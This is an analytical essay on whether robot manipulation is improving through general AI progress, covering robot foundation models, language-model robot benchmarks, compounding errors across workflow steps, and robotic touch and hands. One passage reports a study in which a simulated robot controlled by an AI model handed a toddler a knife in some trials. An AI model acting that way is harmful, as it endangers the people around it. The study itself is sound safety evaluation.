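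The pretraining data, which Figure calls Index, consists of videos that people record of their everyday activities. No chore in the test made up more than 1.9% of it, but even that share could be a lot of video. By early September people were uploading 35 minutes of video every second, or about 50,000 hours a day, and 1.9% of one day's uploads would be over 900 hours. Helix 2.5 may have learned something general from all that video, or it may just have seen many examples of the chores it was tested on, such as making beds.

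Figure, Xiaomi and Physical Intelligence each ran these tests on their own models and chose the tasks. Outsiders can check some of the results, because Xiaomi has published its model and Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, posted four hours of footage from the 30 homes.

### New tasks

In April 2026, Physical Intelligence reported what it called the first signs of transfer to new tasks. Its engineers told a robot running π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which they had recorded no demonstrations. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the robot did part of the job after a few false starts but did not finish. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. After several such sessions, none of which required operating the robot remotely, the engineers used the spoken instructions to train the part of the system that plans the steps. The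 robot could then do the job much better on its own.

Talking a robot through a job is an easy way to teach it, and a power plant technician could do it without knowing anything about machine learning. But it works only if the robot can already carry out each step. A robot that can push a basket can follow the instruction "Push the basket in," but "Tighten it until it feels snug" would be of little use if the robot has no sense of how snug feels.

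The air fryer test also shows how hard it is to tell whether a task is new. After a long search of their training data, the engineers found two recordings of robots closing air fryers, along with some relevant material from a public dataset. The recordings looked quite different from what the robot did in the test, so the robot had still combined old skills in a new way.

Generalist AI's GEN-1.5 can pick up some tasks from a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, without further training, according to 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*. In one test, a robot had learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. When researchers replaced the brush with a banana, it swept with the banana. When they gave it a dustpan, it used its other hand to push the blocks onto the pan and then tipped them into the bowl. Generalist compares the short demonstration to reminding the model of something it can almost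 do.

The start-up Dream Labs went further in October 2026 with Dream-1, a world action model. Its *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) shows the model hanging a mug on a hook, folding a shirt, scooping cat litter and putting a straw into a bottle without training on those tasks. The company describes these as tasks the model "was able to do", so the examples show that such transfer happens but not how often.

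Simulations give a better idea of how often skills carry over to new tasks. Xiaomi tested its model on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. The model succeeded in 80% of attempts at familiar tasks with one step, 57% at familiar tasks with several steps, and 32% at tasks it had not practised that combined familiar skills. On these unpractised tasks, the best earlier result in Xiaomi's comparison was 15%, and π0.5 scored 1%. Transfer to new tasks is therefore improving quickly from a very low level. But loading an unfamiliar combination of dishes is a much smaller change than going from kitchen work to cable repair.

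The model did far worse on RoboDojo, a harder set of simulated tasks, where it succeeded in 14% of attempts on average. With open-ended instructions, it succeeded in under 4%. These were the best results in Xiaomi's comparison.

For now, robot skills carry over mostly by making new tasks faster to learn. Xiaomi fine-tuned its model on four new tasks: packing a phone, refilling a printer with paper, loading laundry and packing a box. With an average of under ten hours of examples per task, the model succeeded in 75% of attempts, while π0.5 succeeded in 40% with the same examples. About four times as much data raised the figures to 85% and 53%, according to Xiaomi (2026). Each task had only ten trials, so the results for single tasks are very uncertain. A robot that succeeds seven times out of ten might have a true success rate from about 35% to 93%.

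Even this form of transfer can bring quick progress. The creator of the Robot Olympics, the household challenges that included the key and the greasy pan, told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what simple robots with cameras could do (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*). They beat his test within months, but they learned each task from hundreds of demonstrations in which a person controlled the robot.

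Physical Intelligence's customers still work this way. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) describes how they record demonstrations, train the model, test it, and use the failures to decide what to record next. The failures vary by job, such as an ingredient that won't stay in its scoop or a factory part that lands in the wrong position, but the procedure hardly changes. It can also be quick. Almond, a robot maker, took four days to train its robot to smooth the edges of spacers used to build more of the same robots.

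Smoothing spacers is light work in a developer's own workshop, so rare trades may be harder. If they were as easy, adapting a general model to them would cost very little.

π0.7 also complicates the company's earlier finding that corrections to a robot's coffee-making did not help it fold boxes. One model now does both jobs, as well as folding laundry, about as well as the specialist models that the company had trained for each. This is partly because Physical Intelligence trained it on data that the specialists had produced. One model can hold many separate skills, then, as Binder's version of the argument requires, though each skill may still need its own data.

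### New bodies

Physical Intelligence also had π0.7 fold laundry with a pair of heavy industrial arms, though the model's training data included no laundry folding with those arms. The arms are much larger than those of the robot used to record the folding data, so the model had to fold differently. It succeeded as often as expert human operators did on their first attempt with the same arms. These operators averaged 375 hours of experience and had recorded the original folding data.

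This is stronger evidence than a success rate alone, because the comparison with people accounts for how awkward the arms are. It also partly supports the commenter on Inference Magazine's article who argued that a capable AI should be able to learn to control an unfamiliar machine.

Dream-1 can control many two-armed robots it wasn't trained on, including the 18-year-old PR2. In February 2026, the same team's earlier model still needed 30 minutes of data from a new robot. The company calls the new result an early sign that skills can transfer between robot bodies.

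So far, this kind of transfer works best between robots that are built alike. Dream-1's robots all have two arms that end in simple grippers. Xiaomi's way of describing movements suggests why a similar build helps. It records where the gripper should go relative to where it is now, as Tₜ⁻¹·T̂ₜ₊ᵢ, where Tₜ is the gripper's current position and orientation and T̂ₜ₊ᵢ is its target i steps later. "Five centimetres forward" then means the same thing for a long arm as for a short one. Gripper commands can't be translated so simply for a five-fingered hand or an excavator's bucket.

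Developers can still adapt a model to a very different machine by training it further. Another of Physical Intelligence's customers, Actor, has a wheel loader in Utah that scoops up material and tips it into a dump truck with nobody in the cab. The loader is relevant to mining, but it needs little of the dexterity used for delicate contact.

### Prediction error and finished work

Developers often measure progress by how closely a model predicts people's movements in recordings it has not seen. Figure trained four versions of its model on increasing amounts of Index data, with the largest dataset eight times the size of the smallest. The prediction error fell so smoothly that the company could forecast the result of the largest run from the smaller ones. Figure calls this a scaling law, like those that guided the development of language models. However, a model can get better at predicting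 people's movements without the robot finishing more tasks.

When there are several good ways to do a task, squared error can favor the worse model. Suppose a cup stands in front of a robot's gripper, and in the recordings people reach around it by 10 cm, half of them to the left and half to the right. A model that always goes left has no error on half the recordings and is 20 cm off on the other half, so its average squared error is 200 cm². A model that goes straight ahead is always 10 cm off, for an average of 100 cm². The second model scores better, although it knocks over the cup every time. Xiaomi's method of starting from random numbers avoids this problem in training, because different starting points can lead to different routes. But Xiaomi still uses squared error to compare its models.

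The average also gives every moment the same weight. If a robot takes ten seconds to plug in a cable and touches the socket for only the last half-second, the contact accounts for 5% of the average. The average error can fall a lot because the robot reaches more smoothly, even if the plug still misses.

Recordings of human demonstrations also leave out the robot's own mistakes. If a small error tips over a cup, the next camera image may show a situation that no demonstrator encountered. A test that compares the robot's predictions with the recordings doesn't cover such situations, because each prediction starts from a moment in a recording.

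Xiaomi's results are more informative than Figure's scaling law because Xiaomi measured both prediction error and task success. As pretraining data increased, error fell and robots finished more tasks in unfamiliar places. But success did not rise in proportion to the drop in error. Making the model larger reduced error much less than adding data did, yet going from the smallest model to the middle one still raised success from 61% to 75%.

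The benefit of extra data is also shrinking. The last doubling, from 10,000 to 20,000 hours, reduced failures from 31% to 25% of attempts. If every further doubling cut failures by the same proportion, it would take about four more to reach 10% and about fifteen to reach 1%. Fifteen doublings would require about 650 million hours of data, or about 75,000 years.

Such a gap no longer looks impossible to close. At the September rate, people would upload 650 million hours of video to Index in about 36 years. Figure plans to collect video a hundred times as fast, which would shorten that to about four months. But raw video of people is less useful to a robot than Xiaomi's gripper recordings, and Figure has to filter out duplicates and cheating.

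The calculation is also too pessimistic for simple tasks, because it extrapolates from only two data points and leaves out other ways developers can improve reliability. Generalist's GEN-1, which had over 500,000 hours of data, averaged 99% success on several simple tasks, up from 64% for the previous generation. Even if data alone is a slow way to make a robot reliable at everything, robots can become reliable at selected tasks much sooner.

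### Epoch AI's fourteen tasks

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain reviewed the evidence on 14 tasks and graded the best robot available for each, whatever its shape.

| Grade | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early research | Assembling flat-pack furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a computer; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
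| Validated in the lab | Sorting packages on a conveyor; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Picking and placing varied items; manoeuvring underwater |

Robots were already used outside the lab for all three tasks that mainly involve moving around, but for only one of the 11 that mainly involve handling things. That one was picking and placing, and companies can design warehouses around the robots that do it. Rivière and Denain explain that small errors matter less in navigation. A robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

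They found that most demonstrations involved a robot fine-tuned for one task in one setting, and they considered the failure of skills to transfer the main obstacle to wider use. Physical Intelligence's robot turned its key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned those particular locks. A Berkeley robot helped a person assemble a shelf, but it could handle only one type of plank, the last piece had special handles, and the person drove all the screws.

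Robots were often reliable because their work was kept uniform. DYNA Robotics used robots to fold over 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months, and 99% passed inspection. The battery maker CATL reported 99% reliability for robots that plug flexible cables into battery packs. But no robot had tried to wire the inside of a computer, where the space is tight and the view is poor. That work is much closer to what an electrician or a chip technician does.

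Some of the evidence has changed since February. Dream-1 put a straw into a bottle without training on the task, whereas earlier demonstrations of inserting small objects showed no transfer to new tasks. Figure's robot made beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, which adds to Physical Intelligence's evidence on tidying bedrooms. There has been less progress in cooking. Rivière and Denain wanted a robot that learns new recipes from a few examples, and cooking a sweet potato with spoken coaching is only a first step toward that.

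Food delivery has the clearest case for a higher grade because Starship's fleet is so large, but that task doesn't require hands. None of the new results involves assembling furniture or connecting cables in a cramped space. Transfer has improved most in household chores, for which developers have the most data, but there is still very little evidence about the repair trades that matter most to AI's supply chain.

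### A test that could settle the question

A stricter test than adding trades one at a time would give a single model unfamiliar tasks from many trades at once, such as splicing cable, replacing a pump seal, clearing a jammed crusher and fitting a part in a vacuum chamber. Developers could train the model on anything beforehand, but they would not know the tasks in advance and could not train it on them afterwards. Outsiders would choose the tasks and check the training data for close matches. A person should first do each task by controlling the same robot remotely, to confirm that its hardware is capable of the work.

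For the test to show with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99% of the time, the robot would have to succeed about 300 times in a row. Testing twenty trades would take 6,000 attempts, more than three times as many as Toyota ran in the real world, and someone would have to put everything back in place after each one. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that tests of language models don't require this work.

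RoboArena, a community project, has volunteers compare two models at a time and computes a rating from the results, as chess federations do for players. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends this approach because it needs fewer expensive trials. It is a good way to find the best model, but it can't show whether that model is good enough. A model that fails nine times out of ten will get a high rating if its rivals fail every time. Some volunteer teams have also left many of their assigned evaluations unfinished, which could distort the ratings.

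The testers would also have to publish a success rate for each trade. A 75% average across twenty trades could mean that a model succeeds in three-quarters of its attempts at every trade. One more general improvement could then make it reliable at all of them at about the same time. The same average could also mean that the model always succeeds at fifteen trades and always fails at the other five, and AI systems would still need people for those five.

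## What changed when general AI models began to control robots

The events of autumn 2026 are the closest yet to a natural test of the argument's third premise, that dexterity will arrive through a general advance and not one trade at a time. In about three months, AI models used mostly for writing, coding and research overtook models built only for robots on several robot benchmarks. If the premise is right, many kinds of manipulation should have improved together, and robots should soon be able to do whole jobs.

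The change was quick. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that general models could not control humanlike robots without a pretrained controller. A chat model with no robotics training could make a robot move a plate from a counter to a stove, but not reliably.

### How a language model moves a robot

A language model's text output must be converted into movement before it can control a robot. *VICTR* (2026) describes one way to do this, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to control a pair of robot arms. Astra first writes a program that sends the arms a new target position 30 times a second and enforces safety stops. The researchers then freeze this program. In each attempt, Astra receives the instruction, live pictures from cameras on the robot's head and wrists, and the measured positions of the arms. It assesses how far the task has progressed, submits one to three seconds of motion, and receives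 new pictures before planning the next movement.

A model can also write a program that computes the whole motion, or train a small policy in simulation to control the robot. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let eight AI agents choose among these methods on simulated robots. When the simulation paused while the agents were thinking, they mostly sent one short movement at a time and checked the result. When the simulation kept running, they relied on programs in 97% of the sampled attempts. A model can also work alongside a specialised robot model. According to *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), Astra can set up the conditions for the specialised model's next action without planning the whole movement itself.

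Checking the result of each movement is essential. In experiments with RoboColiseum, a simulated test, researchers removed parts of the control system one at a time, according to 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average time rose from 32 minutes to 58. Without a record of earlier attempts, the system failed in two of four layouts of a block-placing task. Both times it picked up the block, then kept repeating the same unsuccessful movement.

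Models do worse when they pick from ready-made movements than when they use this loop. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested Astra on a two-armed robot for the data company Toloka. When Astra chose its own movements from what it saw, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at selecting objects, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it could only pick from a list of movements described in words, it succeeded in 25% of attempts on an easier test. Jang had similar doubts about a ready-made command for picking things up.

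Slow thinking still limits how well these models control robots. Wang and colleagues ran 54 tasks, mostly with moving objects or opponents, both with and without pausing the simulation while the model thought. Astra solved 23 with the pauses and 17 without them, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fell from ten to four. Binder expected this problem and proposed leaving fast movements to a separate controller. The agents can sometimes build that controller themselves. In a simulated football match, they had to move two humanlike robots joint by joint. When they had a graphics chip and software for reinforcement learning, they trained a policy in 17 of 20 attempts and won four matches. Without those tools, they wrote the walking motions by hand and won none of 20. All four wins came from trained policies, though the two versions of the match also differed in other ways.

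### Three months of benchmark results

The broadest evidence of improvement comes from Playground, a company that combines the results of many robot benchmarks into a single rating. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (23 November 2026) explains that each 400 points of lead multiplies a model's odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark by ten. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, is about 800 points ahead of π0, which had the highest rating in October 2024. Its odds of outscoring π0 are therefore about 100 to 1.

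The leader's odds against π0 doubled about every five months for two years, but since September they have doubled about every five weeks. Most of the rise since September happened in eight days in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra together added 281 points. A trend that depends so heavily on two releases may not last. Playground also invites developers to request evaluations of their models, so it benefits from interest in its rankings.

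Like RoboArena's, these ratings can't show whether a model is good enough to use, so Playground's count of nearly solved tasks is more informative. On five benchmarks it has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the next three months.

Performance on precision tasks also improved. It had shown no measurable progress in the year to August, but the leading model's odds rose 21-fold in the next three months. This is good evidence for a common factor, because a model built around language might be expected to do worst at fine movement. General models now hold the top two places in the index, while dedicated robot models are still improving at the slower two-year pace.

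Other researchers found the same pattern with the first GPT-6 Astra. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that it beat existing methods by wide margins and worked on many kinds of robot, but its success varied greatly by task. Early reports on real robots, including one from Robocurve, were also encouraging but covered only a few tasks. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) then confirmed Astra's ability on the much larger RoboDojo benchmark. With the same controls, OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 succeeded in under 1% of attempts and DeepSeek-Flash in about 2%, so not all large language models have this ability.

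The RoboDojo test includes insertion tasks in which a small error in the robot's path can ruin the attempt, and tasks that require familiar skills in unfamiliar contexts (*RoboDojo*, 2026). In a version with real robots, the best general model finishes about one in ten of the hardest tasks, according to Playground. Each finished task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in computing for the model.

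Those figures appear to include failed attempts. Playground expects the time and cost to fall to about 3 minutes and $12 if the model finishes nine tasks in ten, purely because it would fail less often. A single attempt must therefore already take about 3 minutes and cost about $12. The model could reach that success rate within a year if it keeps improving at the pace since September, but at the slower two-year pace it would finish only about a quarter of the tasks by then.

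### Walking, piano and laundry

The improvement looks less even when one robot attempts a range of ordinary tasks. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had nine of them control a simulated humanlike robot with three-fingered hands. Each model practised every task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then tried the task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details.

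GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 full successes in 100 attempts, while Claude Fable 5.2 had 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

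Fitting a part onto a cart sounds at least as hard to a person as putting a plate in a rack, yet a model with a perfect score on the conveyor task only occasionally succeeded with a dish. Part of the difference may come from how much error each simulation tolerates. But the same models controlled the same robot in both tasks, so if one underlying skill explained most of the results, that model should have done better with the dishes.

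RoboColiseum found instead that general models beat specialised ones at following instructions and understanding space. At general manipulation, which included opening doors and pouring, all four general models trailed a dedicated model called Paimon. One general model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly. After a prompt to hold the handles, it lifted the pot well with both hands. The prompt supplied practical knowledge that the model either lacked or failed to use. These tests predate the November releases, so the gap may have narrowed since.

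### Sixteen jobs from start to finish

Robots' Last Exam, released on 28 November, tests whole jobs. Its designers drew 5,070 candidate tasks from Anthropic's study of what work robots can do, then used staff manuals, recipes and videos to turn some of them into complete workflows. The first round covered 16 workflows in eight simulated settings, including making milk tea and coffee and scanning goods at a till, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026). The model starts with roughly what a new employee would know and gets no list of steps. The examiners check what it delivers.

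In one version of the exam, the models controlled two grippers that floated freely in space and a camera that they could move anywhere. Claude Fable 5.2 completed five of the 16 workflows this way, Claude Opus 5.5 completed two, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed one. In the other version, the models had to do the same work through a simulated mobile robot with two jointed arms, and none of the nine models completed any of the workflows.

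When Fable succeeded, it was slow, taking about five hours per workflow on average. It used 38% of its requests to work with code and files, for instance to process camera images so it could see more clearly. Astra made no such requests and just alternated between moving and looking.

The designers also tested 80 sub-tasks separately. Opus 5.5 passed 39 of them (48.75%), although it completed only two whole workflows. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Qwen 4 Max each passed more than a fifth of the sub-tasks but completed no workflows.

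### How errors carry forward

Eighty sub-tasks and 16 workflows make an average of five sub-tasks per workflow. Suppose every workflow has exactly five, and Opus has a 48.75% chance at each step whatever happened before. Its chance of finishing a workflow is then

0.4875⁵ ≈ 0.028

or 2.8%, and it should complete about 0.4 of the 16 workflows. In fact it completed two, which is better than this simple calculation predicts. The workflows may differ in length. If half of them had two steps and half had eight, the same rate per step would give 1.9 completed workflows. Opus may also have been good at every step of a few jobs and bad at the rest.

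One would therefore expect a robot that is unreliable at each step to pass half the steps but finish few of the jobs. This unreliability can explain the gap without assuming that whole jobs require a separate ability.

Errors can also carry forward from one step to the next. Examiners set up the correct starting state for each separate test, but in a whole workflow the model has to continue from whatever state its last step produced. Loosely packed coffee grounds spoil the brewing, and an off-centre cup makes the next pour harder.

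Suppose a robot passes each step 90% of the time from a good start. After a third of the steps it passes, it leaves a cup slightly out of place, which cuts its chance at the next step to 60%. Its average chance at every step after the first is then 80% (⅔ × 90% + ⅓ × 60%). It would finish 37% of five-step jobs (0.9 × 0.8⁴), compared with the 59% (0.9⁵) we would expect if every step began from a good start.

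Retries raise the chance of success. If Opus could try every step twice without spoiling anything, its chance per step would rise from 49% to 74%, and its chance of finishing five steps from 3% to 22%. Wang and colleagues measured a similar effect in their exam. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 28% of cases when it had only the robot's sensors and a single run, and in 53% when it could restart and return to saved points. A robot in a real café can't return to a saved point after it spills tea.

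The next table assumes that steps are independent and equally difficult.

| Success at each step | Five-step job | Ten-step job |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

A robot's success rate on whole jobs can therefore be far lower than on single steps, then rise quickly as the steps improve. If success at every step rose from 80% to 95%, the share of ten-step jobs that a robot could finish would rise from 11% to 60%. People who believe in a common factor should expect this pattern, so the low scores on Robots' Last Exam are not evidence against their view.

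But this depends on every step improving. If a robot's success rate reached 99% on nine steps but stayed at 20% on the tenth, it would finish only 18% of the jobs. Anyone who thinks the obstacles are separate would expect many workflows to get stuck this way, each at a step that general progress had not improved.

The zero for all nine models with a robot body is also less decisive than it looks. Fable completed five of 16 workflows with free grippers, which corresponds to a success rate of about 79% per step if every workflow has five steps. If the jointed arms lowered that rate to 50%, Fable would complete an average of only half a workflow out of 16, and it would score zero about 60% of the time. So the arms may have made every step moderately harder or a few steps impossible. Scores for each step with the robot body would show which of these happened.

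### Simulation and the choice of tasks

Nearly all these results come from simulations, where a model can succeed by exploiting unrealistic physics. Robots' Last Exam tested for this by having a real two-armed robot pour water, wipe a whiteboard and lift a rubbish bag. GPT-6 Astra wrote the control programs, and the researchers debugged them in simulation and then left them unchanged. On the real robot, the programs succeeded in 85.6% of attempts. The success rate for each task was 8 to 13 percentage points lower than in simulation.

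That is a good match for materials as different as water, ink and thin plastic. But the real robot ran programs that already worked for short tasks and did not attempt a whole workflow. The designers also did not compare seized bolts, stiff cable or grit.

Before adding a workflow, the designers also had a reference agent complete it with access to the simulation's internal data, which proves that the steps can be done in order. If that agent used the free grippers, its success would not prove that the robot's arms can reach everything they need to.

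The choice of tasks can raise or lower the scores. Wang and colleagues took 456 hard tasks from a collection of 1,156 and left out most of those that a smaller OpenAI model had already solved, so GPT-6 Astra's 34% on the hard set understates what it could do across the whole collection. Step limits also affect the scores. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* found that the usual limits can make Astra look much less capable than it is.

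Playground's 43%, by contrast, may overstate what robots can do if it is taken as a share of real work. Researchers choose benchmark tasks that they can set up, repeat and score, and they have little reason to include tasks that no robot could begin. Robots' Last Exam improves on this by starting from a database of real occupations, but its first workflows are light indoor work. Repair jobs hardly appear in any of these tests.

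### Whether the models were trained for robots

A general model might control robots well because it is intelligent, or because its developer trained it on robot data. Binder's argument predicts the first. To test this, Playground compared the robot ratings of 21 language models with their scores on 13 coding benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 would mean that both lists put the models in the same order. For most models, then, general ability explains much of their skill with robots.

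The newest leading models have higher robot ratings than their coding scores predict. GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 points above the prediction, a factor of nine in the odds, and Fable 5.2 is 190 points above. A measure of general intelligence explains hardly any of the difference. Gemini 4 Carbon, which is much better at coding than its predecessor, gained only 70 points with robots. Playground believes that AI companies have begun to tune their models for robot use, though it acknowledges that it cannot identify the cause from its results.

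Companies probably differ in how much they train their general models for robotics. Anthropic attributed the progress of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, with robots to general scaling, not a concerted effort. *JustRUA* (2026) describes the new approach as using general models with no robot training. But if Vedder is right that GPT-6 Astra learned partly from first-person video and teleoperation, that description doesn't fit the model with the best-known results.

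If the gains came from robot training, the third premise could still hold, because a single model would still have improved at many tasks at once. But the case for Binder's version, in which an AI that has mastered remote work can soon operate machines, would be weaker. Future progress would also be harder to predict, because the gains might be largest on tasks that resemble the training data.

A December study gives another reason to doubt that models can easily act on what they know. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in the same six everyday situations, first in writing and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but they did far worse with the robot, often because they misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the smaller models, brought a toddler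 a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, though such rates are not typical because the situations were designed to provoke failures.

### One advance or several obstacles

The autumn results favour a common factor more than the sceptics would have expected. Precision, walking and long sequences of actions are very different problems, but one kind of model made progress on all of them within months, without a separate research programme for the toy piano.

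The models seldom finish whole jobs, but the stages at which they fail are the best evidence for separate obstacles. Wang and colleagues divided most of their tasks into stages and recorded where each attempt went wrong. When two of the three strongest agents failed the same task, they failed at the same stage 56% of the time, compared with 31% expected by chance. In one task, seven of the eight agents caught a ball in a cup, and all seven then failed to catch it a second time. Models from different companies seem to fail at the same stages, which suggests that some stages are hard in themselves. However, the agents failed most often at the first stage, so part of the agreement may only mean that they had trouble getting started.

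Failure rates also varied with the kind of stage. Once an agent reached a stage, it failed 66% of the time if the stage changed a material, such as wiping something clean, and 20% of the time if it involved a mechanism, such as opening a door. These rates mix different robots and tasks, so they are only a rough guide to what is hard.

Wang and colleagues let agents attempt the same tasks with full access to the simulation, including every object's exact state and unlimited restarts. GPT-6 Astra solved 77% of the tasks this way, compared with 30% using only the robot's sensors. Full access made more difference in precise work. For all eight agents together, the failure rate fell from 80% to 34% at assembly stages with full access, and from 35% to 23% at placing an object.

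The researchers then gave Astra only the exact state of every object. At stages that needed little precision, this recovered 34% of earlier failures, compared with 14% when the task was run again without that help. At precise stages it made almost no difference, recovering 21% against 19%, while restarts recovered 36%. Better perception would therefore help a robot put a tomato in a fridge, but knowing exactly where the parts are is not enough to fit them together. In one attempt, Opus 5.5 held the front guard of a fan more than 36 degrees off its axis, although the guard would seat only within 5 degrees. It kept pushing and moved the whole fan.

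## Whether hands and the sense of touch are a separate obstacle

If a fan guard would not fit into place, a person would probably feel one edge catch and tilt the guard the other way. Most robots learn from camera images and joint positions and have little or no sense of touch. If the lack of touch is why robots fail at fitting parts together, better software may not be enough. The view that software limits robots more than hardware does would then not hold for some of the work that matters most to AI's supply chain.

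### Brooks's argument about missing data

The best-known case for treating touch as an exception comes from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies made the Roomba and several factory robots. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* starts from three successes of machine learning: speech recognition, image labelling and language models. In each case, people had already found ways to record the relevant information for other people. If a listener can understand a telephone call, the signal must contain what a machine needs to transcribe it. But nobody has a good way to record what a hand feels, store it, and play it back to someone else.

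A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to pressure, and others to the faint vibration of an object starting to slip. A video of someone folding a shirt shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press. Teleoperation records the robot's movements, but the operator usually feels very little of what the robot touches and so can't demonstrate how to react to it. Brooks concludes that collecting more of this data will not produce dexterity, because it lacks the necessary information.

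Brooks also thinks developers are wrong to teach robots policies that pick each action from the current sensor readings, because people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go. In mid-2026, he still predicted in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030, though he hoped they would be by 2040.

Some of his evidence is out of date. He cited the Robot Olympics tasks as examples of what robots could not do, but Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* reports that Physical Intelligence then won that contest with cameras and simple grippers. Many tasks that people do partly by feel evidently don't require touch.

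Newer results on data are mixed. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) describes a project, EgoScale, in which more hours of human data steadily lowered prediction error and helped robots complete more of their tasks. But another project, Liber-0, found that 10,000 hours of glove recordings were more useful than two million hours of web video. That fits Brooks's complaint about video, although gloves may be better simply because they track the fingers more accurately.

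### How robot hands compare with human ones

Communications of the ACM's *Why Dexterous Hands Matter for Embodied AI* compares human and robot hands on several measurements. The table combines its figures with newer ones from Pei. (A newton, N, is roughly the weight of a small apple.)

| Measure | Human hand | Robot hands |
|---|---|---|
| Finest detail a fingertip can resolve | About 3 mm | 0.03 to 0.1 mm |
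| Sensitivity to light forces | Notices a change of about 0.16 N at 1 N | Typical error of about 0.03 N below 0.8 N |
| Number of touch sensors | About 17,000 | 1,500 on Xiaomi's 2026 hand |
| Pinch or fingertip force | About 70 to 100 N | From about 15 N to a few dozen |
| Handling small parts | Places 7 mm pegs within seconds | Many tests use parts of a centimetre or more |

The best robot fingertips already beat skin on the first two measures, but no complete hand combines such sensing with human strength, speed and toughness. The first row overstates the robots' advantage because it gives the distance at which a person can tell two points apart without moving the finger. When people slide a finger over a surface, they can distinguish textures that differ by nanometres, according to Inference Magazine.

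The gap in sensor numbers may matter less than it seems. Pei describes a study in which a Shadow hand kept 93% of its performance with 21 sensors instead of 92. Hands are also getting stronger. The Shadow hand has a payload of four kilograms, while the Chinese company Linkerbot rates one of its 20-joint hands for 30 kilograms. Prices have fallen too. A Shadow hand costs over $100,000, while Unitree sells a hand with 22 controllable joints for about $6,500.

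Durability is a more serious problem. Some popular hands fail after about 50 grasps of a five-kilogram object. Manufacturers rate the leading products for 300,000 to 500,000 grasps, but a warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 a day, so it would reach the lower figure in about a month. Pei warns that these figures don't show how often a hand would need replacing, because the loads in the tests may not match the loads at work. He still thinks durability under realistic loads limits hands more than the number of joints does. Tendons would wear out even if better software could make a robot grip more gently.

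### Numb fingers and split hooks

People can handle objects with much less touch than they normally have. Ung, Magnotti and colleagues (2025), in *Acute Loss of Tactile Input Leads to General Compensatory Changes*, numbed the thumb, index finger and middle finger of eleven volunteers, then had them move pegs 6 mm wide in and out of holes 6.5 mm wide. All of them could still do it, though they took much longer and kept their gaze closer to the hand. Brooks himself describes a woman who took seven seconds to pick up and light a match, and about four times as long with numb fingertips.

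These experiments remove only part of the sense of touch. The volunteers could still feel tension in their muscles and see the pegs. *Temporary Nerve Block at Selected Digits Revealed Hand Motor Deficits* found that numbing some fingers also weakened the grip of the others, so the loss affects strength as well as fine control. The volunteers had also spent decades learning to handle things with normal fingers, so their success doesn't show that someone could acquire the skill without fingertip sensation.

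Prostheses provide evidence about both hands and touch. Binder notes that people farm, weld and do construction work with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers that a cable opens and closes. *Case-study of a user-driven prosthetic arm design* (Schweitzer, Thali and Egger, 2018) describes a forensic pathologist who had lost an arm below the elbow and compared a bionic hand costing about $80,000 with a customised cable-driven arm. He found that the bionic hand was too weak for undressing and turning bodies and lost its signal when he sweated. The cable-driven arm, fitted with various hooks and grippers, handled the heavy work, laboratory work and typing, and needed a repair about once every 9 to 12 months.

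But the pathologist had one healthy hand, and the harness of a cable-driven hook lets the wearer feel some of the gripping force, as *Upper limb prostheses* explains. *Learning to use a body-powered prosthesis* found that this information is limited. Such successes are also not typical. A 1985 study cited in *Usability Assessment of Body Controlled Electric Hand Prostheses* found that only 21% of amputees, including some who had lost legs, returned to their old jobs. Three-quarters changed to a different group of occupations, often leaving construction or machining for clerical or service work. Hooks can therefore do much more than their simplicity suggests, but for many manual workers they don't fully replace a hand.

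### Why teleoperation gives a lower bound

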